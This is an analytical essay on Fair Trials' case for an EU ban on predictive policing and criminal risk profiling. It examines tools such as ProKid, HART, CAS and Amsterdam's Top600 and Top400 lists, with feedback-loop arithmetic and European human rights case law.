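# Fair Trials' case for banning predictive policing and criminal risk profiling

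## What did Fair Trials argue, and about which systems?

Predictive policing is the use of data to forecast who will commit crime or where it will occur, so that police can act beforehand. In risk profiling, an authority assigns a person a risk level because they share traits with people who offended or who appear in police records. Police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation services all do this. In 2021 Fair Trials, an international NGO that campaigns on the right to a fair trial, called on the European Union to ban both practices. It argued that they discriminate and treat people as guilty of things they have not done, that the people affected cannot properly challenge them, and that no safeguards would fix these problems.

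### The organisation and its documents

Fair Trials does research, supports litigation, lobbies for changes in the law and works with a network of defence lawyers, academics and other NGOs. When it took up predictive policing and criminal risk profiling, the debate about AI and human rights dealt mostly with privacy and data protection. Fair Trials approached the subject from criminal procedure and asked what a suspect can do about a computer-generated score.

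Fair Trials made its case in three documents. In the earliest, a 2020 policy paper for EU officials titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, it asked mainly for regulation, with an outright restriction on some uses. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that would forbid a few uses of AI and allow others as "high-risk" systems, subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. The draft put police and court risk tools in the high-risk group. Fair Trials responded that August with *EU Commission ‘AI Act’ Consultation*, asking for a prohibition instead.

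Fair Trials then published its evidence in September 2021 in *Automating Injustice*, a report built around thirteen case studies from the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ukraine, and England and Wales. Its researchers used freedom of information requests, published studies, and interviews with lawyers and with people the systems had affected. In March 2022 Fair Trials, European Digital Rights (a network of digital rights groups) and other organisations repeated the demand for a ban in a joint statement.

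### The systems

A person-based system scores or lists individuals by their supposed risk of offending. West Midlands Police in England led work on the National Data Analytics Solution. One of its models would score everyone known to the police on how likely they were to commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within 24 months. In Roermond, in the Netherlands, police gave points to passing cars for features such as a Romanian number plate or a route from Germany towards the local shopping centre. A high total alerted officers, who could stop the car and check the identity of everyone in it.

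Place-based systems forecast where crime will happen and don't score individuals. SKALA, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, combines crime reports with weather and neighbourhood data to map where burglaries and car thefts are likely. Police respond in those areas with a heavier presence, traffic checks or covert surveillance, which can affect anyone there.

Authorities also use similar tools later in the criminal process. Durham police in England used HART, a machine-learning model that sorted suspects into high, moderate and low risk of reoffending. Only suspects in the moderate group could enter a rehabilitation programme and so avoid prosecution. Probation staff in England and Wales use OGRS, a formula that estimates the probability of reoffending within two years from age, sex and criminal record. Some of their reports to sentencing courts rely on it. Catalan prisons assess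 every inmate with RisCanvi, whose score informs decisions about day release and conditional release.

These tools vary greatly in sophistication. HART counts the votes of 509 decision trees, while OGRS needs only a handful of facts about a person. Fair Trials treated them together as automated decision-making (ADM) systems, its broad term for software whose outputs make or influence decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. It argued that simple and advanced tools raise overlapping problems of design and purpose and cause similar harm. This seems right. A boy whom the police keep visiting at home has the same grievance whether a neural network or simple addition produced his name, and a ban on machine learning alone would leave police free to go back to simple addition. However, the category is so broad that some of Fair Trials' complaints, such as the one about neural networks that even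 experts cannot interpret, do not apply to the simplest tools in it, such as checklists.

### ProKid, from record to referral

ProKid, a Dutch police tool for children, is the first case study in the report. The name covers more than one tool, and Fair Trials conflated them. The original, ProKid 12-, dealt with children under 12. Police in the Gelderland-Midden region developed it, and three other regions joined in pilots from mid-2009.

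The process began with police records. Fair Trials described two databases, one for "criminal facts" (criminal records and evidence) and one for "criminal opinion" (circumstantial information such as officers' observations). A child could be included in the calculation as a suspect, but also as a victim or witness.

*Pilots ProKid Signaleringsinstrument 12- geëvalueerd* (Abraham, Buysse and colleagues, 2011), the official evaluation commissioned by the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, gives the full rules. The program counted the child's own police registrations over the past year. It also counted incidents at the child's home address and registrations of the other residents over the past twelve years. The child's count and the address count each produced a colour. Where a cell below lists alternatives, any one of them was enough.

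| Colour | Child's own registrations | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| White (no sign of risk) | At most 2 as victim or witness | At most 2 incidents there, and at most 5 registrations of other residents |
| Yellow (risk may be developing) | 3–9 as victim or witness; or 1 as suspect in a minor offence; or missing once | At least 3 incidents; or more than 5 registrations of residents; or 6–14 of the two combined |
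| Orange (problem child or problem address) | 10 as victim or witness; or 5 as victim or witness in different types of incident; or 5 as suspect in minor offences; or missing more than once; or 1 as suspect in a serious offence | 15–29 combined; or 1–2 reports of domestic violence; or 1 of child abuse |
| Red (alarm) | 2 as suspect in serious offences | 30 or more combined; or more than 2 reports of domestic violence; or more than 1 of child abuse |

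The address's colour rating could then raise the child's. An orange address moved a child from white to yellow. A red address moved a child from white or yellow to orange, and from orange to red.

Under the police scheme, a girl who had witnessed one incident in the past year and whose home had three reports of domestic violence in the past twelve would be rated white on her own record but orange because of her address. A boy at the same address who had been registered as a victim ten times would be rated red, a category the scheme described as "criminal youth" or "alarm address", even if nobody had suspected him of anything. Fair Trials, relying on other research, added that a link to a high-risk friend could also raise a child's rating, but the rules in the evaluation cover only people at the child's address.

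Red, orange and yellow all required follow-up. A police "quality controller" checked each report by hand and decided whether to refer the child to the youth care agency. Some referrals led to help from a local service and others to a child protection inquiry. Fair Trials stressed the possibility of an inquiry and parents' fear of losing their children.

The developers wanted to catch criminal careers early and to find children growing up in dangerous homes. Counting the times a child was a victim makes good sense for the second aim. Fair Trials objects to its use for the first, because the same count, in the same police file, also marked the child as a possible future offender.

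Between September and December 2010, ProKid placed 2,444 children in the red, orange or yellow groups. Abraham and colleagues judged 1,542 of these reports correct, so about 37% were not. Fair Trials took this to mean that over a third of the children had the wrong risk level. The faults were system errors, registration errors and reports based on irrelevant incidents. This is a bad result for a tool that sends children's names to the authorities, but the 37% cannot be used as a rate of false predictions of crime. The evaluators did not test whether ProKid predicted later behaviour, because they thought an earlier study had settled that.

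Of the 1,542 children with correct reports, the controllers referred 681 to youth care. Police had already referred another 529 in the ordinary way during the previous six months, youth care was already involved with 37, and 295 cases were pending. Abraham and colleagues estimated that between 115 and 202 of the children whom police referred through ProKid were both new to the care services and in need of help. Fair Trials did not mention this benefit, which was real but small, at most about one such child for every twelve flagged. The evaluators also found no difference in how agencies followed up the three colours, so the grading seems to have served little purpose.

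### Is ProKid still in use?

In December 2022 the Dutch justice minister told the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, that police had phased out ProKid 12- in 2019. Fair Trials therefore described the tool in the present tense after police had stopped using it.

The later version, ProKid Plus, was a different instrument. *De predictieve validiteit van het vroegsignaleringsinstrument ProKid Plus* (Delsing and Scholte, 2016) reports that its developers built it from police data on 31,771 young people to estimate the risk of a future violent or property offence. Amsterdam used it once, in July 2016, to select people for the Top400, a list of young people on whom the city, police and care services focus. Fair Trials wrote that 125 people entered this way and that the Top400 also targeted victims and witnesses. The minister disputed this in the answers to the Tweede Kamer, saying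 that every entrant needed at least one arrest as a suspect and that officials checked each name by hand.

The minister also noted that ProKid Plus did not learn from data by itself and so was not AI. Amsterdam nonetheless stopped using it because young people and their parents found its weighting of risk factors hard to follow. That supports Fair Trials' decision to include systems that don't use machine learning. Police had begun work on a successor for people under 23, ProKid 23-, but as of December 2022 they had not built it, and nobody had decided whether to use it.

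Dutch police also stopped using RTI-G, which estimated a person's risk of violence, because they could not adequately show its usefulness, necessity or quality, the minister told the Tweede Kamer (2023). Preselect Recidive, a police tool for estimating reoffending in youth justice, was still in use in 2025, when the government promised the Tweede Kamer that police would list it in the public register of algorithms. A 2023 check found that the tool predicted slightly less well than before, but better than a professional's judgement alone, according to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house. A general ban would give up that advantage.

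### The argument in outline

Fair Trials did not number the steps of its argument, but they reduce to six.

1. Police and court records show whom the authorities stopped, arrested and prosecuted. They are a poor guide to who commits crime, and they carry past discrimination into the predictions.
2. A risk score describes a group. It shows that a person resembles people with a certain rate of offending, and cannot reveal what this particular person will do.
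3. Authorities act on the score, through surveillance, stops, arrest or detention, before anyone has proved the predicted offence. This undermines the presumption of innocence, the right to be treated as innocent until proved guilty according to law.
4. People often do not know that a system has scored them, or cannot learn how, and so cannot contest the result. A human decision-maker is a weak protection because of automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's output.
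5. These faults lie in the data and the purpose of the systems, so testing, disclosure and oversight cannot remove them.
6. Where safeguards cannot prevent serious harm to fundamental rights, the law should prohibit the practice.

Fair Trials could support the principle in the last step by pointing to the draft AI Act, which already prohibited certain uses of real-time biometric identification. The claim that safeguards cannot work is much easier to dispute, because a reader could accept all the complaints about data, innocence and secrecy and still conclude that Europe needs strict rules rather than a ban.

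Fair Trials' complaints also fit some systems better than others. A burglary prediction map does not identify suspects, so it affects the presumption of innocence only through how officers treat people in the marked streets. Courts use sentencing tools on people who have already been convicted, though of a past offence and not the predicted one.

### What the ban would cover

*Automating Injustice* recommends prohibiting law enforcement, judicial and other criminal justice authorities from using AI or automated decision-making to "predict, profile or assess people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour". The ban would cover policing systems that assess individuals, as well as tools used in prosecution, sentencing and probation. It would apply even to systems that only advise an official, as nearly all of them do.

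Read literally, it leaves out place-based systems, since a map of likely burglaries does not assess any person's risk. Such a map also falls outside the report's second category, because Fair Trials reserved its proposed safeguards for systems with no predictive function. Fair Trials made the widest version of its demand in the consultation response, which does cover place-based systems. It asked for a ban on using historic data to forecast crime in geographic areas for law enforcement decisions. The ban would also cover using AI to generate reasonable suspicion, and to justify steps from surveillance and stop and search through to pre-trial detention, sentencing and probation.

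It is unclear whether the ban would cover Amsterdam's Top400. Fair Trials classed it as a risk-modelling system, but the city maintained, in the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, that it used no selection algorithm after the 2016 trial and simply added up arrests and "care signals". If software does the adding, Fair Trials' definition of automated decision-making seems broad enough to cover it. If an official does it on paper, the city could put the same young people on the same list without breaching the ban.

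Fair Trials would let other uses of AI in criminal justice continue under strict conditions. It called for independent bias testing before and during use, open-source processes without trade secrecy, and outputs that suspects and the public can understand. Authorities would have to notify people when a system may have influenced a decision about them, give written reasons that disclose its influence, and offer a way to challenge both the decision and the system. In its 2020 paper, Fair Trials said it would welcome, for example, software that searches police or court decisions for patterns of error or discrimination.

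This permission is limited further because Fair Trials wanted the law to prohibit any system that cannot be proven non-discriminatory. The proof requires criminal justice data broken down by race, ethnicity and nationality, which most EU countries either forbid collecting or do not routinely collect. Fair Trials acknowledged that the tests were not feasible in much of Europe.

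## Do police records make these predictions discriminatory?

A burglary enters a police database only if a victim reports it or an officer discovers it. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so police record it mostly in the places where they look for it. Fair Trials concluded that a model built on such records will mostly predict what the authorities will do next.

Fair Trials cited figures on stops to show that police attention is uneven. In England and Wales in 2019/20, police were over nine times as likely to stop and search a Black person as a white person, and 76% of all searches led to no further action. In a 2018 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, 66% of respondents of Sub-Saharan African origin in Austria said that police had stopped them in the past five years. One Dutch study found inequality in sentencing too, with first-generation Antilleans and Turkish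 people receiving sentences 8% and 11% longer than other people.

These figures do not show how much of the gap in stops comes from prejudice, since where police patrol and who is out on the street could also explain part of it. Whatever the cause, groups that are stopped more often are overrepresented in the database. Even a search that finds nothing leaves a record, and some developers use such records. An early model in the National Data Analytics Solution, for example, counted how many times police had stopped and searched a person.

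### The feedback loop

Fair Trials argued that new police records reinforce the skew in existing ones rather than correct it. In the feedback loop it described, a prediction directs police attention, that attention produces new records, and those records strengthen the prediction.

Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B. How the next 100 records divide between the districts depends on how police assign patrols and on who finds the crime.

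| Where patrols go | Who finds the crime | New records (A / B) | Total (A / B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the records | Police | 60 / 40 | 120 / 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | Police | 100 / 0 | 160 / 40 | 80% |
| All to the district with more records | Half police, half victims | 75 / 25 | 135 / 65 | 67.5% |

If police divide patrols between the districts in proportion to recorded crime, the error in the records does not grow, but police never discover that the districts are alike. If they send all patrols to district A, its share of recorded crime climbs towards 100%.

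This mechanism works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with 60 red balls for district A and 40 black balls for district B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When patrols are equally likely to find crime in both districts, the expected share of red balls stays at 60% however long this continues, rather than moving towards the true figure of 50%. Chance moves the actual share up or down early on before it settles, nearly always between about 50% and 70%.

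A modest real difference between the districts has a much larger effect. If patrols find a crime on 50% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B, then at the start A yields 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 discoveries a day and B yields 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so A supplies 65% of the new balls. This raises A's share, which brings more visits to A and raises its share again. In the long run A gets almost every patrol, although it has only 56% of the crime. This happens even if B has more balls at the start.

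The software can correct for this by giving less weight to discoveries in places where police look more often. If 60% of patrols go to A, it keeps a random 40% of the discoveries there and 60% of those in B. If crime is equal, 60 discoveries in A and 40 in B both count as 24. More generally, let *p* be A's share of patrols, and *a* and *b* the chances of finding crime on a visit to each district. The expected additions are *p*(1 − *p*)*a* for A and (1 − *p*)*pb* for B. Their ratio is *a* to *b* for any value of *p*, so the urn moves towards the true shares. However, this method discards much of the data, and police must know which records came from patrols. It also corrects only for where officers go, not for whom they choose to stop there.

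Victims report crimes regardless of where the patrol is, so their reports weaken the loop but do not always remove it. In the last row of the table, A's share approaches 75% instead of 100%.

### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The best-known evidence that real police records could drive such a loop comes from Lum and Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They studied drug use because a US national health survey provides data on it that does not come from the police. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population resembling Oakland's and estimated that the rate of drug use was fairly even across the city. But drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

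Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on Oakland's drug crime records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police towards Black people at about twice the rate of white people, though the two groups used drugs at similar rates. To test for feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in the areas the algorithm targeted and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger gap in crime between those areas and the rest.

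Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports and not arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest. She added that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police data with the survey, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. These answers are reasonable, but the 20% was an assumption, and police records of drug possession are especially unreliable. The American news outlet The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not use actual predictions from PredPol. The study is good evidence that the loop can occur, but it does not show how strong the loop is in a city that forecasts burglary.

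In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used a field experiment instead. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map, chosen at random, showed either an algorithm's forecasts or a police analyst's, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

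The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts' (p = 0.70), or between the boxes themselves (p = 0.40). Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but those boxes also had more crime. The ratio of arrests to reported crimes was about the same in two divisions. In the third, it was 8.5% with the algorithm and 14.9% with the analysts.

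This is evidence against the idea that an algorithm must make arrests more unequal. However, the algorithm was compared with analysts in the same police force. If the force's records were skewed, both maps could be skewed in the same way, and the experiment would find no difference. The experiment was also badly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because analysts could later use records made on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether arrests in general were biased and that they lacked data on stops and searches. They thought pessimism might be warranted for systems that use arrests or personal information. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol.

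*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses Baltimore data from 2019–2020 to compare PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police map past crime and patrol where it is densest. In the 300-day simulations, all the methods produced feedback loops and racial bias. PredPol's bias grew faster, but on average PredPol was fairer and more accurate than the hot-spot methods. When all crime records were included, patrols mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. So feedback loops amplify whatever pattern the records start with, and that pattern does not always disadvantage minorities.

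### How ethnicity and poverty enter a score

Developers can also introduce bias through the data they choose. They sometimes use ethnicity or nationality openly, but more often use a proxy, a data point such as a postcode that stands in for a protected trait.

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which Dutch police adopted nationally in 2017, forecasts crime by area. One of its original inputs was the number of "non-Western" residents with at least one foreign-born parent. The category was odd, since it treated people of Japanese and Indonesian origin as Western and people of Turkish origin as non-Western. The police removed this input in 2017 but kept data on incomes, benefits, house prices, family size and distance to the nearest known offender. Fair Trials argued that these are likely proxies for ethnicity and that they discriminate against poor people in any case. It noted that CAS had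 no matching input for wealth, such as the number of millionaires.

Fair Trials did not measure how closely the remaining inputs correlated with ethnicity or how much they changed the forecasts, so its claim that they acted as proxies for ethnicity in CAS is plausible but unproven. Its complaint about poverty needs less proof because CAS used benefits data directly.

The bias is much plainer in Roermond. Police there studied theft at the shopping centre and found that about 60% of suspects were Dutch and about 22% came from Eastern Europe. They then built the Sensing Project around "mobile banditry", a category defined to exclude Dutch nationals. They also associated this category with Roma, although Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity and so had no national figures to support the link. The project gave points for a Romanian number plate because of this focus.

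The system also contained a feedback loop. When officers stopped a high-scoring car, its details went into the police system even if they found nothing, and that record raised the car's score on its next visit. A Romanian family whom police wrongly suspected on one shopping trip would look more suspicious on the next.

HART, the Durham model that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending, used less obvious proxies. Its developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, with 34 pieces of information about each suspect. Most of these pieces concerned criminal history, but two were based on postcode. One of the two came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the data company Experian that sorts households into types. Its "Asian Heritage" type described extended families in cheap terraced houses whose members, when they had jobs, usually did low-paid work. Durham police removed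 Mosaic after Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, exposed its use.

HART's developers had themselves warned of a feedback loop. If police responded to forecasts by targeting high-risk postcodes, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would feed into later versions of the model. The developers thought postcode was unlikely to be a proxy for race in largely white Durham, but admitted that nobody had tested this.

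Fair Trials also criticised HART's accuracy, which was 62% overall and 52% for its high-risk predictions, and called the overall figure little better than a guess. That comparison is unfair, because a blind guess among HART's three risk groups would be right about a third of the time. A better test is whether HART beat the rule of putting everyone in the most common group, but Fair Trials did not give the figures for that. The developers had also deliberately made HART overestimate risk, because they treated missing a dangerous person as a worse mistake than wrongly rating someone high-risk. Suspects wrongly rated high-risk lost the chance of rehabilitation instead of prosecution.

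### Unequal errors

A tool can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use OASys as their main assessment of an offender's risks and needs. The prison and probation service's own research, as Fair Trials reported it, found that the two OASys formulas predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders. Staff therefore had worse information about minority offenders, though the finding doesn't show whether their scores were too high or too low.

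Youth justice professionals in Catalonia use SAVRY, a structured questionnaire that leaves the final judgement to them. Researchers compared it with machine-learning models and found the models more accurate overall but less fair. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly rated foreigners as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards.

Such a gap can arise even if a tool treats the same score identically in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group X reoffend, and 20 of 100 people in group Y do. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

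| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance that a non-reoffender is flagged | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in X is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Y, even though the tool seems fair by two sensible measures. Developers can narrow this gap only by making the tool treat the groups less equally in some other way, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. If X's higher rate partly reflects heavier policing, the tool harms its members in a second way, by overstating how many of them reoffend. This is a better argument for Fair Trials' pessimism than most of the arguments Fair Trials made. It also applies to any probation officer who judges risk imperfectly, so it does not by itself show that software is worse.

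### When is an unequal effect unlawful?

An unequal effect is not always discrimination in law. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) sets out the main rules. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, without adequate justification. Amnesty counts using proxies for race to select people as direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the authorities cannot justify it. Several inputs that are each only weakly linked to ethnicity can together create such a disadvantage.

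Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can justify a difference in treatment if it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. "Necessary" means that no less discriminatory policy would achieve the aim. When the difference is based on race or ethnicity, the European Court of Human Rights also demands "very weighty reasons" and applies this test as strictly as possible. Amnesty notes that states almost always fail it. EU equality legislation, by contrast, allows direct discrimination only where the law lists a specific exception.

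In February 2024, the Court applied its case law on racial profiling in *Wa Baile v. Switzerland*, a case about a Black Swiss man whom police had stopped for an identity check on his way to work. It found against Switzerland and held that states need clear rules to protect people from arbitrary police action. The case involved no algorithm, but a state could hardly escape that duty by letting software choose whom to stop.

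The Sensing Project would be very hard to defend under these rules. It gave points for a foreign number plate, and Roermond police admitted to Amnesty that they could not properly measure whether it prevented theft. A burglary map is a closer case. A claimant would first have to show that the map burdened an ethnic group more than others. Preventing burglary is a legitimate aim, but the police would then have to show that they needed the map to achieve it. The Los Angeles experiment would help them little. Brantingham and colleagues reported that crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm and 3.5% with the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

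### Would every system discriminate?

In 2021 Fair Trials called it "questionable" whether any system could avoid discriminatory results. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a joint paper that Fair Trials helped draft the following year, states without qualification that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes".

Later investigations by campaigners have mostly supported the stronger view. Ferris and Lyall (2025) brought together research from Belgium, France, Germany and Spain in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch. They found that most of the systems relied on historical data, often from police forces with a record of ethnic profiling. According to France's human rights ombudsman, police there are 20 times as likely to stop young men they perceive as Black or Arab as they are to stop the rest of the population. Ferris and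 Lyall concluded that the systems lead to racial and socio-economic profiling and called for a ban. Ferris was also a named contact for *Automating Injustice*, so this support is not wholly independent.

Some of the systems Ferris and Lyall described rate places by features such as street lighting, bus stations, bars and benches. They saw similar dangers of bias in these systems, but data on such features does not include a history of unequal stops. The argument about police records therefore applies only if developers used police data to decide which features were risky.

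Amnesty International went further and called risk profiling "inherently discriminatory". It surveyed 133 scientific publications and a decade of investigations in nine countries. Some of its clearest evidence of unequal results comes from outside policing. In Sweden, for example, journalists found that a benefits agency's fraud model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes, and the system was later shut down. This makes similar results in policing more likely but doesn't prove them, because checking welfare claimants for fraud is too different from mapping burglaries.

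The evidence does not support the 2022 claim that all systems will "reinforce" discrimination against minorities. A system reproduces discrimination if it passes on the inequality already in the records, and reinforces it if it makes that inequality worse. The Los Angeles experiment found no sign that forecasts made the racial pattern of arrests worse than analysts did. In the Baltimore simulations the bias grew, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods. A correction to the urn model stops one kind of feedback loop. The 2021 wording is well supported, especially for person-based systems that count stops, unproven police intelligence or where someone lives.

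Another argument for the stronger conclusion does not depend on faulty records. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares an algorithm that forecasts crime from past patterns with one that searches camera footage for suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both may send police to the same neighbourhoods. But the crime history is useful as evidence only because injustice has shaped where crime happens, whereas footage of a suspect would be evidence in a fair society too. On this view, a forecast can be unfair even if it is accurate, which answers the common defence that the police simply go where the crime is. However, the same reasoning also counts against an analyst who marks the same streets on a paper map, and so against much ordinary policing that Fair Trials did not ask anyone to ban.

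## Does acting on a risk score deny people the presumption of innocence and a fair trial?

Fair Trials also objected that even if a forecast were free of bias, police would be acting against someone over a crime that has not happened. It listed surveillance, searches, fines, arrest, loss of benefits and the removal of children as possible consequences of a high score. These actions may be based on a person's associates, background or past contacts with police, and in most cases there is no charge or trial. Fair Trials concluded that these systems undermine the presumption of innocence by their very purpose.

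### Amsterdam's Top600 and Top400

Amsterdam started the Top600, a list of persistent offenders, in 2011 and added the Top400 in 2015. The Top400, since renamed Safe Alternative, is for people aged 12 to 23 with shorter records and signs of trouble at home or school.

*Person-centred approach*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch public register of government algorithms, sets out the criteria as of September 2025. They focus on "high-impact crimes" such as robbery, burglary and serious violence.

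| | Top600 (main category) | Top400 / Safe Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Police record | 3 arrests for high-impact crime in 5 years, or 1 arrest plus 33 incidents as a suspect; and a suspicion of such a crime in the past 2 years | 1 arrest for high-impact crime in 5 years, or 2 arrests for lesser offences in 2 years |
| Convictions | 3 in 5 years, at least 1 for high-impact crime; under 21, 1 for high-impact crime is enough | None required |
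| Other | Brought before a prosecutor or examining magistrate over a high-impact crime | 3 "care criteria", such as truancy, a child protection measure, involvement in domestic violence or an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14 |

Suppose police arrest a 15-year-old once for a street robbery, then release him. He has witnessed violence at home, is under a child protection order and has missed a lot of school. He would qualify for the Top400 and stay on it for at least two years, though no court has convicted him of anything.

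The Top600 is based mostly on arrests and convictions, though PILP's *Top400* (2022), a critical report by a Dutch public-interest litigation group, calls it a "predictive identification programme". The Top400 relies more on prediction. According to Fair Trials, the city asked districts and neighbouring municipalities for their ten most "troublesome" young people, then built the original criteria from what those young people had in common. This procedure picks out traits of young people officials had already noticed, without testing whether people with those traits later commit crime.

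Fair Trials also wrote that the Top600 counted appearances before a "bankruptcy judge", and took this as evidence that the list targeted people with money problems. This looks like a translation error, because the Dutch title *rechter-commissaris* can mean either a judge who supervises bankruptcies or an examining magistrate in a criminal case, and the list's criterion is about high-impact crime.

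The evidence about penalties is better. Dutch prosecutors promised to "punish quickly, severely and consistently", to seek higher sentences for robbery and to pursue listed people for minor offences too. Under a policy called "Very Irritating Policing", officers used their discretion to act against small infringements by people who did not cooperate. Eline Groenendaal, a defence lawyer, said police kept fining one of her clients on his moped, and that he lost a new job after Top600 staff rang his employer. One mother of a child on the Top400 said staff threatened to have children removed if a family refused the care on offer.

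Police arrested another of Groenendaal's clients whenever they were looking for a street robber, and usually released him after a day. Those arrests helped keep him on the list. The conviction criteria limit this effect, because old convictions eventually fall outside the five-year window, but repeated mistaken arrests could still keep someone on the list longer. These accounts come from a lawyer and from people on the lists, so they don't show how common such treatment was.

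In 2020 the Dutch broadcaster NPO reported that more than a third of the young men on the Top600 were of Moroccan descent. In its consultation response, Fair Trials gave the same proportion for the Top400, apparently confusing the two lists. Because police stop people so unevenly, the figure is a reason to suspect discrimination, but it can't show how much of the overrepresentation comes from biased policing.

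The programme also had no demonstrated effect on reoffending. *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023) compared its members with other prolific offenders. Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, acknowledged that there was no sign that the Top600 reoffended less than the control group. That weakens the best defence of the extra penalties, that they prevent crime.

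Amsterdam has since abolished the Top600. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter to the council of a neighbouring town that took part, describes a single approach to replace both lists from 2026. Police, care workers and others nominate people, and the partners decide using fixed criteria and an assessment of each person's circumstances. The partners also dropped the aim of keeping younger siblings out of crime, because outsiders had begun to assume the siblings were involved. The new approach relies less on arithmetic and more on judgement, so a ban on automated systems might not cover it.

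### A model for crimes that nobody had committed

Both Amsterdam lists required at least an arrest, but the English model for predicting a first serious gun or knife offence, part of the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), did not. According to Fair Trials, it counted past offences, but also how often someone had been a victim, how often their name appeared in intelligence reports, and whether they had close links to people charged with serious violence.

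In early tests the model had a precision of 54%, meaning that its predictions were correct for about 54 of every 100 people it flagged. Wired reported in August 2020 that a coding error had spoiled the training data, and that after correction the predictions were correct for fewer than one in five of the people flagged. Fair Trials still gave the 54% figure a year later.

A 2017 ethics review of NDAS, by a group at the Alan Turing Institute and an independent police ethics panel, warned of "the reversal of the presumption of innocence on the basis of statistical prediction". The reviewers asked whether police may single out people who have not offended and perhaps never will. Police had not started using the violence model when *Automating Injustice* appeared, so the model is evidence of what police hoped to do, not of harm to anyone it scored.

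### What the law protects

The legal presumption of innocence is narrower than the moral idea. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives it to everyone "charged with a criminal offence", and Article 48 of the EU Charter uses similar terms. Under the more detailed Directive 2016/343, EU countries must ensure that the prosecution proves guilt, that any reasonable doubt benefits the accused, and that officials do not publicly refer to a suspect as guilty before a court has decided. The directive applies from the moment someone is suspected or accused of an offence until the final verdict.

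The European Court of Human Rights looks beyond formal labels and holds that a "charge" can begin when the authorities notify someone of an allegation, or when their actions on a suspicion substantially affect that person. Someone becomes a suspect when the authorities have plausible reasons to think they were involved in an offence, as the Court held in *Brusco v. France* (2010) and *Bandaletov v. Ukraine* (2013). These definitions require an offence to have taken place, so a teenager whom a model flags as at risk of committing a stabbing in the next 24 months isn't suspected of any stabbing.

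Fair Trials thought the systems clearly violated the presumption of innocence morally, but called it "unclear" whether they also broke the law. It cited two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that count against its case. In *Raimondo v. Italy* (1994), the Court held that special police supervision of a suspected mafia member was not comparable to a criminal sanction, because it was meant to prevent offences. In *Gogitidze v. Georgia* (2015), it held that Article 6(2), which protects the presumption of innocence, did not apply to the confiscation of property from a former official's family in civil proceedings.

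The more recent judgment in *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017) suggests that people can challenge preventive measures even when these are not criminal penalties. An Italian court had put a man under supervision for two years because it considered him dangerous. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, again found that this was not a criminal penalty. But it ruled that Italy had breached his freedom of movement, because the law was too vague about whose behaviour could justify supervision. It also found that he was entitled to a public hearing under the part of Article 6 that covers civil rights.

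The right to liberty gives firmer protection against arrest. "Reasonable suspicion" requires facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed an offence. The Convention also allows detention to prevent a crime, but in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), a case about football hooligans, the Court said the authorities must be trying to prevent a concrete and specific offence. They cannot detain someone merely because they think that person has a tendency to offend. An arrest based only on an NDAS score would almost certainly fail this test.

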